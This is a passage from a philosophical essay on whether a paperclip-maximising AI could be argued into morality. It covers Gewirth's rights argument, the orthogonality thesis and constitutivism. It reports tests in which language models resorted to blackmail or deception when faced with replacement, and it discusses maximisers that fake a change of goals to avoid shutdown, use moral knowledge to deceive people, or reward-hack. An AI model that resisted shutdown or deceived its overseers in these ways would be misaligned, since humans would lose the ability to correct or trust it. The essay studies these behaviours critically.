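The philosopher Martin Golding objected that these two claims may not conflict. "I must have electricity" could mean only that the maximiser needs electricity for its goal, while "others may cut it off" means that no duty forbids them to. Similarly, a chess player must save a threatened queen to have any chance of winning, but the opponent may still take it. Golding also argued that an amoralist can decline to talk about rights. Such an agent neither claims the right nor asserts that others may interfere, so it does not contradict itself.

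In a reply to Golding appended to *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth says that not all rights are moral. Some are legal, and Gewirth thinks others are "prudential" rights, which agents claim on the basis of their own purposes. People can claim a right without anyone else agreeing to it, as slaves did when they claimed a right to freedom against their masters.

Gewirth adds that even an amoralist needs the word "ought". If the maximiser can survive the power cut only by starting a generator, it must accept "I ought to start the generator". It must then accept "I ought to be free to start it", and so "The technician ought not to stop me". Because the maximiser needs the technician's restraint in order to act at all, Gewirth thinks it must regard this restraint as owed to it, which amounts to claiming a right.

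The weakness of this reply is that "ought" seems to change meaning partway through. At first it means that starting the generator is the best way to get more paperclips. If it keeps that meaning, the last sentence means only that there will be more paperclips if the technician stays away, which is true but doesn't give the technician a duty. Universalising that claim commits the maximiser only to granting that people would achieve more of their own purposes if it left them alone, which it already knew. So the maximiser needs to want non-interference, but it doesn't have to claim a right to it.

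### Beyleveld's defence

Critics have often made a related objection, most influentially Bernard Williams in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Suppose Agnes claims a right to freedom because she needs it. Brian needs his freedom too, so he can make the same claim. But his need gives Agnes a reason to protect his freedom only if she needs him to be free, and often she doesn't.

In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld agrees that Agnes's need alone wouldn't commit her to anything about Brian, but says the critics have misread the argument. The argument starts from the principle that if Agnes wants to pursue an end, she ought to pursue whatever is necessary for it or give up the end. Freedom and well-being are necessary for every end, so Agnes must accept that she ought to defend them from interference against her will.

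Agnes may not want to go on being an agent, so her wants can't explain why she must accept this. Beyleveld argues that accepting it is part of understanding what an agent is. Her need for freedom and well-being determines what she has a right to, but she must claim a right in the first place because she is an agent, and Brian is an agent too.

Beyleveld supports line 5 with what Gewirth called the argument from the sufficiency of agency. Suppose the maximiser says it has its right because it makes paperclips, rather than because it is an agent. It must then say it would lose the right if engineers reprogrammed it to make staples. But it would still be an agent, and every agent must claim the right. To avoid the contradiction, it has to accept that being an agent is enough to have the right.

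This is a better defence than Gewirth's reply to Golding, because it doesn't try to turn one agent's need into another's duty. But it requires the maximiser to accept a principle about what it *ought* to do, and the maximiser can choose effective means without one. The maximiser may also have an accurate description of itself, including its dependence on electricity, and know that humans are agents with needs of their own. Beyleveld has to say that it still doesn't understand what it is to be an agent, but it is hard to see which fact it has missed.

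Even if Beyleveld is right, the maximiser can reject the principle and still be an agent, since he says explicitly that the argument doesn't imply otherwise. Beyleveld also offers a more modest argument, that anyone who already believes in equal concern and respect for all agents must accept Gewirth's principle. This could matter a lot for human rights law, but it doesn't apply to the maximiser, which has no such belief.

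### A right to make paperclips

Suppose the maximiser does claim a right. In *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, the legal scholar Donald Regan (1999) argues that what an agent must claim depends on its purpose. His main example is Zeke, whose only purpose is to worship the god Baal. Zeke needs the freedom to worship Baal but not the freedom to worship the rival god Marduk. If he claims a right to what he needs and grants everyone the same right, everyone has a right to worship Baal.

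Regan also imagines a woman whose only final purpose is to stop the Three Gorges Dam in China. She has no reason to want anyone, including herself, to be free to build it, and she values her own abilities only for their use against the dam. Similarly, the paperclip maximiser needs the freedom to make paperclips, so it would have to grant everyone a right to make them. This right wouldn't protect a farmer's tractor from being melted down unless the tractor was being used to help make paperclips.

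Gewirth would reply that freedom is a general capacity, which we can't divide into freedom to make paperclips and freedom to make staples. Regan answers that governments have often allowed one religion and banned others, so freedom from outside interference is easy to divide. He thinks we can divide the inner power of choice as well. If Baal cares only about the correct movements, Zeke would be content for priests to steer his body with electrodes in his brain. The maximiser would similarly welcome a device that made it unable to choose staples.

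Gewirth also argued that Zeke contradicts himself if he says that only worship of Baal deserves religious freedom, because he would claim that freedom if he worshipped Marduk. Regan sees no contradiction, since Zeke can say that if he worshipped Marduk, he would wrongly think he had this right. The maximiser can answer the argument from the sufficiency of agency in the same way. If someone reprogrammed it to make staples, it would claim a right to make them, but it doesn't have to endorse that claim now.

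Regan does accept some limits on which rights an agent can reserve for itself. Mary, an Irish-American, wants to climb Dhaulagiri, a mountain in the Himalayas. If she claims a right to climb it, she can't restrict that right to Irish-Americans, because her ancestry has nothing to do with her purpose. So a maximiser whose goal is "that there be paperclips" can't reserve for itself the right to make them, but it has no wish to.

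A maximiser whose goal is "that my goal be served" can't use Regan's reply as easily. If it claims a right to pursue its own goal, whatever that goal is, it has to grant the staple-maker the same right. This maximiser would have to reject line 4, whereas the agent-neutral one could accept a right to make paperclips and still be just as dangerous.

Regan thinks most agents are committed to more than their current projects. If a pianist can't explain why playing the piano is worthwhile without implying that playing the violin is too, she should also value other people's freedom to play the violin. But the maximiser has no wider view of what is worthwhile that could extend its concern beyond paperclips.

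### Checking the proof by computer

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller (2018) translated Gewirth's argument into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows. They needed a logic of obligation and a way to handle the word "I", which refers to whoever uses it. They first proved a weak version of the conclusion, on which each agent can truly say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being".

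This weak version doesn't require anyone to recognise anyone else's right. In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a proof of a stronger version, in which each agent can truly say "Every agent has a right to its freedom and well-being".

To make the proof work, they had to add several premises that Gewirth hadn't stated as premises.

| Added premise | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| Being an agent is an essential property. | Anyone who is an agent from their own standpoint is also an agent from everyone else's. |
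| If something is possible, and an agent necessarily regards it as good, it ought to be the case. | It turns the agent's need for freedom and well-being into an obligation. |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. | It extends the obligation to the conditions that make freedom and well-being possible. |
| Someone interferes with something exactly when it cannot come about. | It turns that obligation into a duty of non-interference. |

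They also assumed that every agent could have freedom and well-being and could lack them.

The premise about goodness contains the step that the maximiser refused. In symbols, it says that for every individual a and every state of affairs φ,

◇φ → O( φ | □Good(a, φ) )

Here ◇φ means that φ is possible, and Good(a, φ) means that a regards φ as good. □ adds that this holds as a matter of meaning, whoever is speaking, and O(φ | ψ) means that φ ought to be the case given ψ. The "ought" in the formula is unqualified, rather than relative to a's purposes. A maximiser that needs electricity for paperclips can deny that such an "ought" follows.

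The premise also applies to every individual, not just the speaker, so a maximiser that accepted it would already grant that whatever humans necessarily regard as good ought to be the case, if possible. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that the move from "I" to everyone is purely logical and needs no universal moral principle. The last step of the proof is purely logical, but it works because the earlier premise already covers everyone.

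Because the premise about interference uses "exactly when", it oddly implies that somebody was interfering with a person's well-being if a drought made that well-being impossible. A more careful definition might avoid this but would require a new proof.

A companion program found a small model, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which all the premises are true, so they don't contradict one another. The proof shows that the conclusion is true if the premises are. A computer can't settle whether the premises are true or whether the formulas capture what Gewirth meant. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) say in a later paper, *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, that they don't aim to defend Gewirth's theory. They describe the problems they fixed as minor, but the added premise about goodness is the main point in dispute for the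 maximiser.

### Kornai's bound on artificial general intelligence

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, the mathematician and linguist András Kornai (2014) hoped that a verified proof could protect humanity from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with at least human levels of autonomy and rationality. No AGI can square the circle with ruler and compass, however intelligent it is and whatever its goal, because doing so is mathematically impossible. Kornai wanted Gewirth's principle to bind AGIs in the same way. He estimated that safety would require no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, a standard no physical safeguard could meet.

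Kornai claims that if the argument turns out to be error-free, it will "trump the Orthogonality Thesis" for AGIs that can reason well enough to understand it. These AGIs would then have to respect the freedom and well-being of others, whatever final goals Bostrom's thesis allows them. The claim depends on several conditions.

The argument must first pass formal verification, and Kornai wants a proof without further axioms. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof doesn't meet this standard, because it needs the added premises. They call it a first step towards assessing Kornai's claim and say the value of their work doesn't depend on whether he is right.

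The AGI must also see itself as an agent and recognise humans as agents. Kornai worries that it might regard us as we regard insects, especially given how badly we treat each other. He suggests, among other things, that an AGI should play it safe and assume that anything that looks and acts like an agent is one. He leaves open whether anyone can prove that it must assume this.

Finally, the AGI must act on the conclusion. Kornai admits that the "pain of contradiction" is mild, since people constantly do things they know they shouldn't, such as eating another slice of cheesecake. He hopes that more intelligent AGIs will restrain the others, and that someone will prove that any AGI that rejects Gewirth's principle must fall behind in reasoning power, but he calls these ideas speculative.

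This last condition reveals a flaw in the comparison with mathematics. Nobody can square the circle, even if they think they have, but people violate one another's rights every day, whether or not Gewirth's argument is valid. A proof would limit what an AGI could consistently believe about rights, but it would limit the AGI's behaviour only if the AGI avoids acting against what it is committed to believing.

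The paperclip maximiser may fall outside Kornai's bound. He says that something without a voluntarily selected goal is an instrument, not an agent, and that if a compulsion is too strong for a machine to override, the responsibility lies with its creator. A maximiser whose engineers fixed its goal seems to fit this description. Kornai thinks the main threat comes from such semi-autonomous machines rather than from fully autonomous ones.

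### Machines that only seem to be agents

In the 2018 preprint of Hooker and Kim's article, Hooker discusses Gewirth's view that it is irrational to deny that other people are agents. He is "not certain that it is valid beyond the realm of human agents", though he doesn't explain why. He is asking what humans owe to machines, such as a household robot that left the dishes unwashed. He thinks similar arguments apply once we choose to interact with a machine as an agent, provided its reasons really explain its behaviour.

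Kornai needs the argument to work in the other direction, from machines to humans. Beyleveld would say that it applies to both, because it relies only on what agents need in general. Humans need breathable air to stay alive, and a differently built agent might need something else, but this doesn't change the principle.

Agnes can't be certain that anyone else is an agent. Beyleveld argues that she should still treat anything that behaves like an agent as one, as far as she can, because she would violate the principle by treating a real agent as a mere thing but not by treating a mere thing as an agent.

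Gewirthians have begun to apply this kind of reasoning to existing AI systems. The AI company Anthropic placed language models in simulated companies and gave them harmless goals and access to software tools. When something threatened a model's goal or its simulated company planned to replace it, some models resorted to blackmail or deception. Tests on 16 models from several developers found similar patterns. A Gewirthian analysis from April 2026 treats this behaviour as evidence of "ostensible agency", meaning that the systems act for purposes and adapt to their situation. It doesn't claim that they are full moral persons or that they accept anyone's rights.

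The tests are consistent with the maximiser's refusal at line 4, since a system can act to prevent interference without conceding anything to the people it blackmails. They don't refute Gewirth, because his argument is about what agents must accept, not what they will do.

The same analysis recommends treating such systems as if they were agents when wrongly denying their agency would risk more harm than wrongly ascribing it. But it gives human safety priority, and allows people to contain or shut down a dangerous system unless a milder measure would be enough. On this view, engineers could treat a paperclip maximiser as if it were an agent and still switch it off, because the human lives it threatened would matter more than its survival.

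## Would a mind able to reason about anything give up a fixed goal?

Gewirth's argument is meant to bind any agent that acts for purposes, however limited its mind. Another argument against the maximiser assumes that it is very intelligent and that its reasoning is universal, in the sense that it can reason about any subject. Such a mind can also reason about its own goals, so some critics expect it to notice that paperclips aren't worth pursuing above everything else.

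Müller and Cannon present this as a dilemma for people who think AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the case for that danger from two premises:

1. Machines could realistically become superintelligent, and humans would then be unable to control them.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first and merely instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal, in the second. An argument is invalid if its key word changes meaning, so defenders of this one have to use the same meaning in both premises.

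If they choose general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful. A person raised to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on this goal and revise it. A superintelligence might still pursue its original goal because it couldn't reflect on its goals, didn't reflect on them, reflected but didn't revise them, or revised them but didn't act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so we would need substantial new arguments to believe that a superior mind wouldn't.

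If the defenders choose instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it realises that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would improve its chess. To realise this, it has to consider its wider situation as well as chess moves. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a machine could do this but never question its goal.

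They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general gives up the battle only to win the war, and hasn't asked whether the war is worth winning. The paperclip maximiser can be just as flexible about everything except its goal of making paperclips.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

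Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent maximiser could reflect on its final goal and thinks it might sometimes do so, but he expects that this would hardly ever lead it to change the goal. It needs a standard to compare two goals, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips.

Suppose the maximiser has 50,000 paperclips and a factory that can make a million a year for ten years. It wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. If it keeps its present goal, it expects to end up with 50,000 + 10 × 1,000,000 = 10,050,000 paperclips. If it switches, it expects to close the factory to protect a nearby river and have only the original 50,000, so it keeps its goal. Learning more about rivers wouldn't affect the comparison unless it changed how many paperclips the maximiser expected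 from either choice.

The same reasoning applies to goals that seem more sensible. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants their team to win. He points out that a change of goal would be bad by the footballer's current goal, because they might then join the other side. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen basic desires, and found that instrumental rationality biases even these agents towards preserving their desires.

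In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Once an agent gives up the goal of making paperclips, ignoring the means to it doesn't break this rule. The three accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but they don't think abandoning it is a mistake.

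This argument works best if the agent drops its goal in an instant. Suppose the maximiser can press a button at noon that will rewrite its goal at one o'clock. At noon it still wants paperclips, and by definition it takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most of them. Pressing the button is a poor way to get paperclips, so it won't press it, whether or not doing so would be irrational. The problem of having to choose while still holding the old goal may matter more for real AI systems, which need not fit the definition.

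The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips by some deeper measure of value, and switch goals. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would, by definition, never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes part of what he was trying to defend, that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal.

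### When changing the goal leads to more paperclips

A paperclip maximiser can sometimes get more paperclips by changing its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, its captor will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden.

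The maximiser obeys, and it might do so even if it distrusted the offer. Suppose it could make 10¹² paperclips by refusing if the threat were a bluff. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the captor will keep its promise of 10¹⁷ paperclips, obeying yields an expected 0.01 × 10¹⁷ = 10¹⁵ paperclips, a thousand times as many.

James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström describe several cases of this kind in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. In most of them, the agent cares how others will treat it, others can at least partly observe its goal, and the agent expects that changing its goal will better serve the old one.

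| Situation | How the maximiser changes its goal | Why it expects more paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Its programmers may switch it off. | It gives their wishes as much weight as paperclips. | They let it keep running. |
| It has to agree with another agent on how to split $100, or both get nothing. | It comes to hate getting less than $80. | The other agent will probably settle for $20. |
| Blackmailers may threaten it. | It comes to hate giving in to blackmail. | They leave it alone. |
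| It expects to meet enemies who will want to harm it. | It comes to hate green paperclips. | Its enemies make green paperclips, which its old goal counts like any others. |

In the first case, the maximiser could promise to look after its programmers, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of staying switched on with its old goal and would then make a million paperclips, so it expects to make 100,000. If it visibly changes its goal, it will certainly stay on but will make only 500,000, because it will spend half its effort on the programmers' wishes. Changing is better than keeping the old goal, but pretending to change would yield the full million if the programmers believed it, so they have good reason to demand evidence that is hard to fake.

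If the machine has really changed its goal, the change lasts. In the story, when the machine becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It searches itself for a hidden virus that its earlier self might have planted to restore the old goal.

A series of such changes can defeat the original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser ally, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. A third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Both now value thumbtacks enough to agree, because peace would bring many more of them. The former paperclip maximiser has approved every change, but it ends up wanting a world without paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have adopted a goal at the start that also made it refuse any later change that was worse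 by its original standard.

How much an agent changes its goal depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than all others to keep its goal. If competition is so fierce that any small disadvantage is fatal, agents might give up almost everything they originally cared about in order to survive. These cases give Müller and Cannon little support, because the maximiser changes its goal for the sake of paperclips, not because it has discovered something better.

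### Understanding ethics without acting on it

Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo whose only goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. They don't seem to suppose that it could also think "Keeping a promise is better than not keeping it" or "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

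Häggström answers that a thought may be accessible to a machine in the sense that the machine can consider whether it is true, or in the stronger sense that the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider every thought that we can, but its intelligence may lead it to reject some of them, just as intelligence helps a mind to reject false claims such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

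A machine whose only goal is to win at Go might consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, because the number of wins is one of the things held equal. If it means less pleasure and more suffering, the machine may well agree, but pleasure and suffering aren't part of its goal. Häggström thinks people revise their goals more readily than such a machine partly because they don't know clearly what they want. He compares the maximiser's dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

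Häggström accepts that his argument would fail if there were objective moral truths, if every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if anyone who knew them had to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it, but doesn't rule it out. He adds that even if it holds, it might not save us, since the true morality could require a superintelligence to replace us with something that feels more pleasure.

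Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, questions whether internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily linked, would help. In a 2020 survey, about 41 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45 per cent favoured the opposite view. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Dung grants the stronger version, on which moral judgements motivate everyone who makes them.

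He then considers a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but doesn't feel moved by it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor is making a sincere moral judgement when saying "I ought to keep my promise", perhaps because the professor doesn't fully grasp what "ought" means. Similarly, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. This could happen even if internalism is true, because internalism would imply only that the machine hadn't made a genuine moral judgement.

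Müller and Cannon could object that a machine incapable of genuine moral judgements isn't superior to us in every domain. On Dung's account, though, this incapacity is the lack of a certain kind of motivation. The machine could still predict what a good person would do, write better ethics papers than any human and use this knowledge to deceive us.

Existing language models show a good deal of moral understanding. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we therefore can't just assume that a superintelligence would have a primitive grasp of morality or of our instructions. The paper describes asking a model to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused because this would cause unnecessary harm. This is evidence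 that a machine would not misunderstand what we want, but it is weaker evidence about what the machine itself wants, because a maximiser that needed our trust would give the same answer.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "wisdom" for the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing and "intelligence" for skill in pursuing it, though it concedes that the boundary isn't sharp. Someone who adopts these terms can agree with Müller and Cannon that the maximiser lacks something important but deny that it lacks intelligence. This leaves open whether a machine could become capable enough to threaten us without also becoming wise in this sense.

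### What counts as a paperclip?

All this assumes that the maximiser knows exactly what it wants. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that it could. It would have to decide whether paperclips include staples, simulated paperclips, 20-nanometre clips too small to hold real paper, and clips so flimsy that they would snap on first use. Most importantly, it would have to decide whether an ordinary-looking paperclip still counts if nobody could ever use it, because all the paper and people are being turned into paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the maximiser is much less dangerous.

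Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so Petersen thinks the machine would have to learn its final goal. But it's hard to see how anyone could do that, a puzzle he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything.

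People nevertheless seem to learn final goals. Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, and we think he has improved. He may have wanted happiness all along, but happiness is so vague a goal that he had to work out what it consists of as well as how to get it. According to specificationism, practical reasoning includes making vague goals more exact in this way. Petersen proposes overall coherence as the standard for doing so, because it can guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. For instance, if one version of the goal both requires and rules out paperclips under 20 nanometres, the machine has to resolve the conflict.

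Smith's convergence argument had no effect on the maximiser because it had no scattered desires to unify. Petersen's machine does have many possible versions of its goal to unify. But coherence alone won't make it choose a harmless version, because a machine that counts every clip-shaped object can be as coherent as one that counts only useful clips.

Petersen therefore adds an argument about the machine's relation to other agents:

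1. A coherent agent's plans must fit with those of its future selves. Parfit's man, who ignores future pain on Tuesdays but minds it when Tuesday comes, fails this requirement.
2. Software can copy and split itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate program that carries on its goal. Bostrom suggested that we might tell such agents apart by their goals, as "teleological threads".
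3. These threads also run backwards. The maximiser directs its successors towards its goal, just as its designers directed it towards theirs. To find out what its goal is, it should therefore consider why they wanted paperclips, which was presumably to hold paper together.
4. The designers' goals are connected in turn with other people's. Even if the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on a former boss at an office supply shop, the machine would see no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's.

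The machine would end up looking for a coherent way to take account of all these goals, and Petersen thinks this amounts to ethical reasoning.

The third step is the hardest to accept. The maximiser wants its successors to share its goal because this will produce more paperclips, but that gives it no reason to serve the people who came before it. Humans can know that natural selection favoured having descendants and still use contraception. The designers' intentions are good evidence of what they meant by "paperclip", but they will guide the machine only if it already wants to do what its designers meant. An engineer could try to give the machine that aim, but it would then have a different final goal from the maximiser in Bostrom's example.

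Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent. He also accepts that his argument may not apply to a very simple goal. If programmers specified the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip so exactly that the machine had nothing left to work out, he says, we would still be in serious trouble.

### Choosing one's own goals

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) thinks that no goal can be that exact. Suppose the programmers specify a paperclip's length in metres. A metre is the distance light travels through a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so the specification depends on the meanings of "light", "vacuum" and "second", which depend on our theories of physics. If those theories turn out to be wrong, the machine will have to reinterpret its goal.

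Totschnig compares this to an order from the past that mentions phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in. We could read the order as the people who gave it did and conclude that nobody can carry it out, or we could try to work out what they would have wanted if they had known what we know. Since nobody can predict how a superintelligence would make such choices, he counts the process as full autonomy, meaning that the agent decides for itself what its goal will be.

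However, the machine can change how it understands its goal without becoming less single-minded. If new physics leads it to count slightly different objects as paperclips, it will fill the world with those instead. Such a change seems unlikely to make it care about people, just as redefining the metre did not change anyone's mind about the length of a table.

Totschnig considers his second argument incontrovertible. A general intelligence would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal has force only if some higher value or principle supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that its own values justified. People have traced values to the objective world, reason, evolution and the individual will. On each of these views, Totschnig expects the machine to change its original goal once it finds values in or through that source.

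But the maximiser could understand that people justify their goals by appealing to values and still not need a justification for its own goal. Yudkowsky's maximiser pursues paperclips without ever asking whether that goal is justified. An agent also has to stop justifying somewhere, because if every goal needs support from a higher value, we can ask what supports that value in turn. Totschnig needs to explain why the maximiser can't stop at paperclips.

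If Totschnig is right, we don't need to fear a paperclip maximiser, but we also can't hope to control a superintelligence by giving it the right goal, because a machine whose original goal was to serve humanity could give that up too.

The physicist David Deutsch also thinks general intelligence requires freedom to revise one's aims. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. This search has no predetermined objective, because objectives are "ideas like any others", which the thinker invents and improves along the way. Chess programs have improved since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 by focusing ever more narrowly on moves likely to win. An AGI could decide halfway through a game to make the most interesting move instead, or invent a new game.

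Deutsch leaves open that someone could force such a mind to serve one aim, and he warns that "mentally warped (or enslaved)" AGIs could be weapons. But he thinks confining someone's creativity to "a monomaniacal channel" makes them worse at overcoming unexpected difficulties. As evidence he cites human prehistory, when he believes societies trained children to conform so thoroughly that there was almost no innovation for hundreds of thousands of years.

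The comparison with prehistoric societies is loose, because they discouraged new ideas about almost everything, including tools, whereas the maximiser would welcome any idea that might lead to more paperclips. A scientist who spends decades on one problem can still be very inventive. Deutsch would have to show that a mind loses its creativity if it can think about every goal but always returns to the same one.

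### Goals that come from training

Deutsch expected that anyone building an AGI would have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Developers still rely heavily on such training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system tries actions, and a reward function scores the results. Training makes actions that lead to high scores more likely.

Dung sees the way AI systems are trained as some evidence that goals and abilities are independent. He argues that developers can train a system to become excellent at earning reward from almost any reward function. If they choose the function badly, the system still pursues the reward. For example, some systems that play video games have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended.

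Müller and Cannon could reply that such a system has only instrumental intelligence, like AlphaGo, and couldn't reflect on its goals. Dung himself leaves open whether developers could use just any reward function to train a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some functions work, a superintelligence's abilities would limit which goals it could have. He also notes that a system's goals are harder to identify if its developers trained it in other ways.

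Dung argues that opponents of the orthogonality thesis need to show that a mind must have certain goals to learn certain abilities. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested something similar, drawing partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. He proposes that learning to respond to the morally important features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, it would be difficult to remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. But the evidence comes from humans, who grow up depending on other people and needing to get along with them. A machine might learn about people without depending on them in this way.

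*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. Classical decision theory makes the same assumption when it treats an agent's knowledge and preferences as independent variables. If intelligence and values usually develop together, we should be less worried that a paperclip maximiser will arise by accident. But a machine that cared only about paperclips would judge any new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce.

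## Does it matter to a maximiser that it fails the test?

Suppose that one of the universality tests works after all, and proves that the paperclip maximiser is irrational or isn't an agent. This could give the maximiser a reason to change, or it could help us predict what the maximiser will do. Either could be true without the other. A smoker, for example, may have an excellent reason to stop and never do so, or may stop because an illness has spoiled the taste, without thinking about reasons at all.

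### "Why should I be an agent?"

Failing the test gives the maximiser a reason to change only if the norms of agency have authority over it. Constitutivists such as Korsgaard think they do, because following these norms is part of what it is to act. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that this argument leaves out a step. He imagines someone who accepts everything a constitutivist says about action and then asks why they should act. "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", this person says. A shmagent is very like an agent but lacks the aim that constitutivists think makes something an agent.

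Enoch compares agency to chess. Trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess, so someone who isn't trying to do this isn't playing chess. Silverstein's *The Shmagency Question* (2015) explains the comparison with a game in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but the player should get up and leave. The correct move matters to me only if I have a reason to play. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency, so constitutivists can prove only that if I have a reason to be an agent, I have a reason to follow the norms of agency. On his view, the reason to be an agent has to come from somewhere else.

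The maximiser could judge whether failing the test matters by counting paperclips. Suppose that to become an agent it would have to give up every plan that not everyone could accept, and that it would end up with ten million fewer paperclips as a result. It would get nothing it wants in return, so it would stay as it is.

### Is there anywhere outside agency to stand?

The philosophers David Velleman and Luca Ferrero reply that agency differs from chess because nobody can ask Enoch's question without already being an agent. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues first that every other activity falls within agency, since playing chess and deciding to stop are both actions. Second, a chess player can put the game aside while considering whether it is worth playing, but only an agent can consider whether to be an agent. People can leave agency, for instance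 by taking a sleeping pill, but they decide to take the pill by weighing reasons. Velleman, quoted by Silverstein, says that anyone without the aim of agency is "not in the business of practical reasoning" and so can't demand reasons for acting.

On this view, the shmagent's speech is self-defeating, because anyone who sincerely asks for a reason has joined the practice they claim not to care about. Ferrero accepts that some beings are completely indifferent to the standards of agency, but these beings don't ask for reasons. If one of them happened to make the sounds of the shmagent's speech, those sounds would not count as a challenge to the standards.

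Silverstein also defends constitutivism, but thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word for agency. He can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but that doesn't make the office inescapable. He thinks the important point is that only beings who can act on the basis of reasoning have reasons to act. An agent can sensibly ask whether to stop being one for a while, as people do when they consider taking a nap. But a sleeping person has no reason to wake up, because nobody wakes up for a reason.

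Enoch (2011) answers in *Shmagency revisited* that being unable to leave an activity doesn't make its norms binding. His example is a reluctant patriot, who thinks patriotism is unjustified but can't help caring how the national tennis team does. The patriot can still ask whether they *should* care. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* gives a harsher example, a made-up game of stealing food from children. The rules determine who plays it well, but a player who couldn't stop would still have no reason to steal the food.

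Enoch adds that it doesn't matter who asks the question. If a philosopher wrote a paper arguing that nobody should write papers, the author would be inconsistent, but the argument might still be sound, and other people who write papers would have to answer it.

Constitutivists have a better reply than inescapability, which is that their view doesn't require a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* compares reasons to colours. If a hundred objects are red because of how their surfaces reflect light, we don't need another red thing to explain why they are red. Similarly, the nature of agency might explain all our reasons for acting without our having a further reason to be agents. This seems to meet Enoch's demand. But constitutivists still have to explain why the standards of agency produce reasons when the standards of chess don't, and the paper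 only sketches a possible explanation.

### A system that never asks

Yudkowsky's maximiser never asks for reasons. If its search for ways to get more paperclips counts as practical reasoning, the maximiser is an agent, but that reasoning seems to require only that it find good means to its end, which it does. If the search doesn't count, the maximiser is in the same position as the parrot. It might recite the shmagent's speech to delay engineers who had come to switch it off. Ferrero is probably right that such a being raises no challenge to constitutivism, because a theory of reasons doesn't have to persuade every being, but this doesn't help the engineers switch it off.

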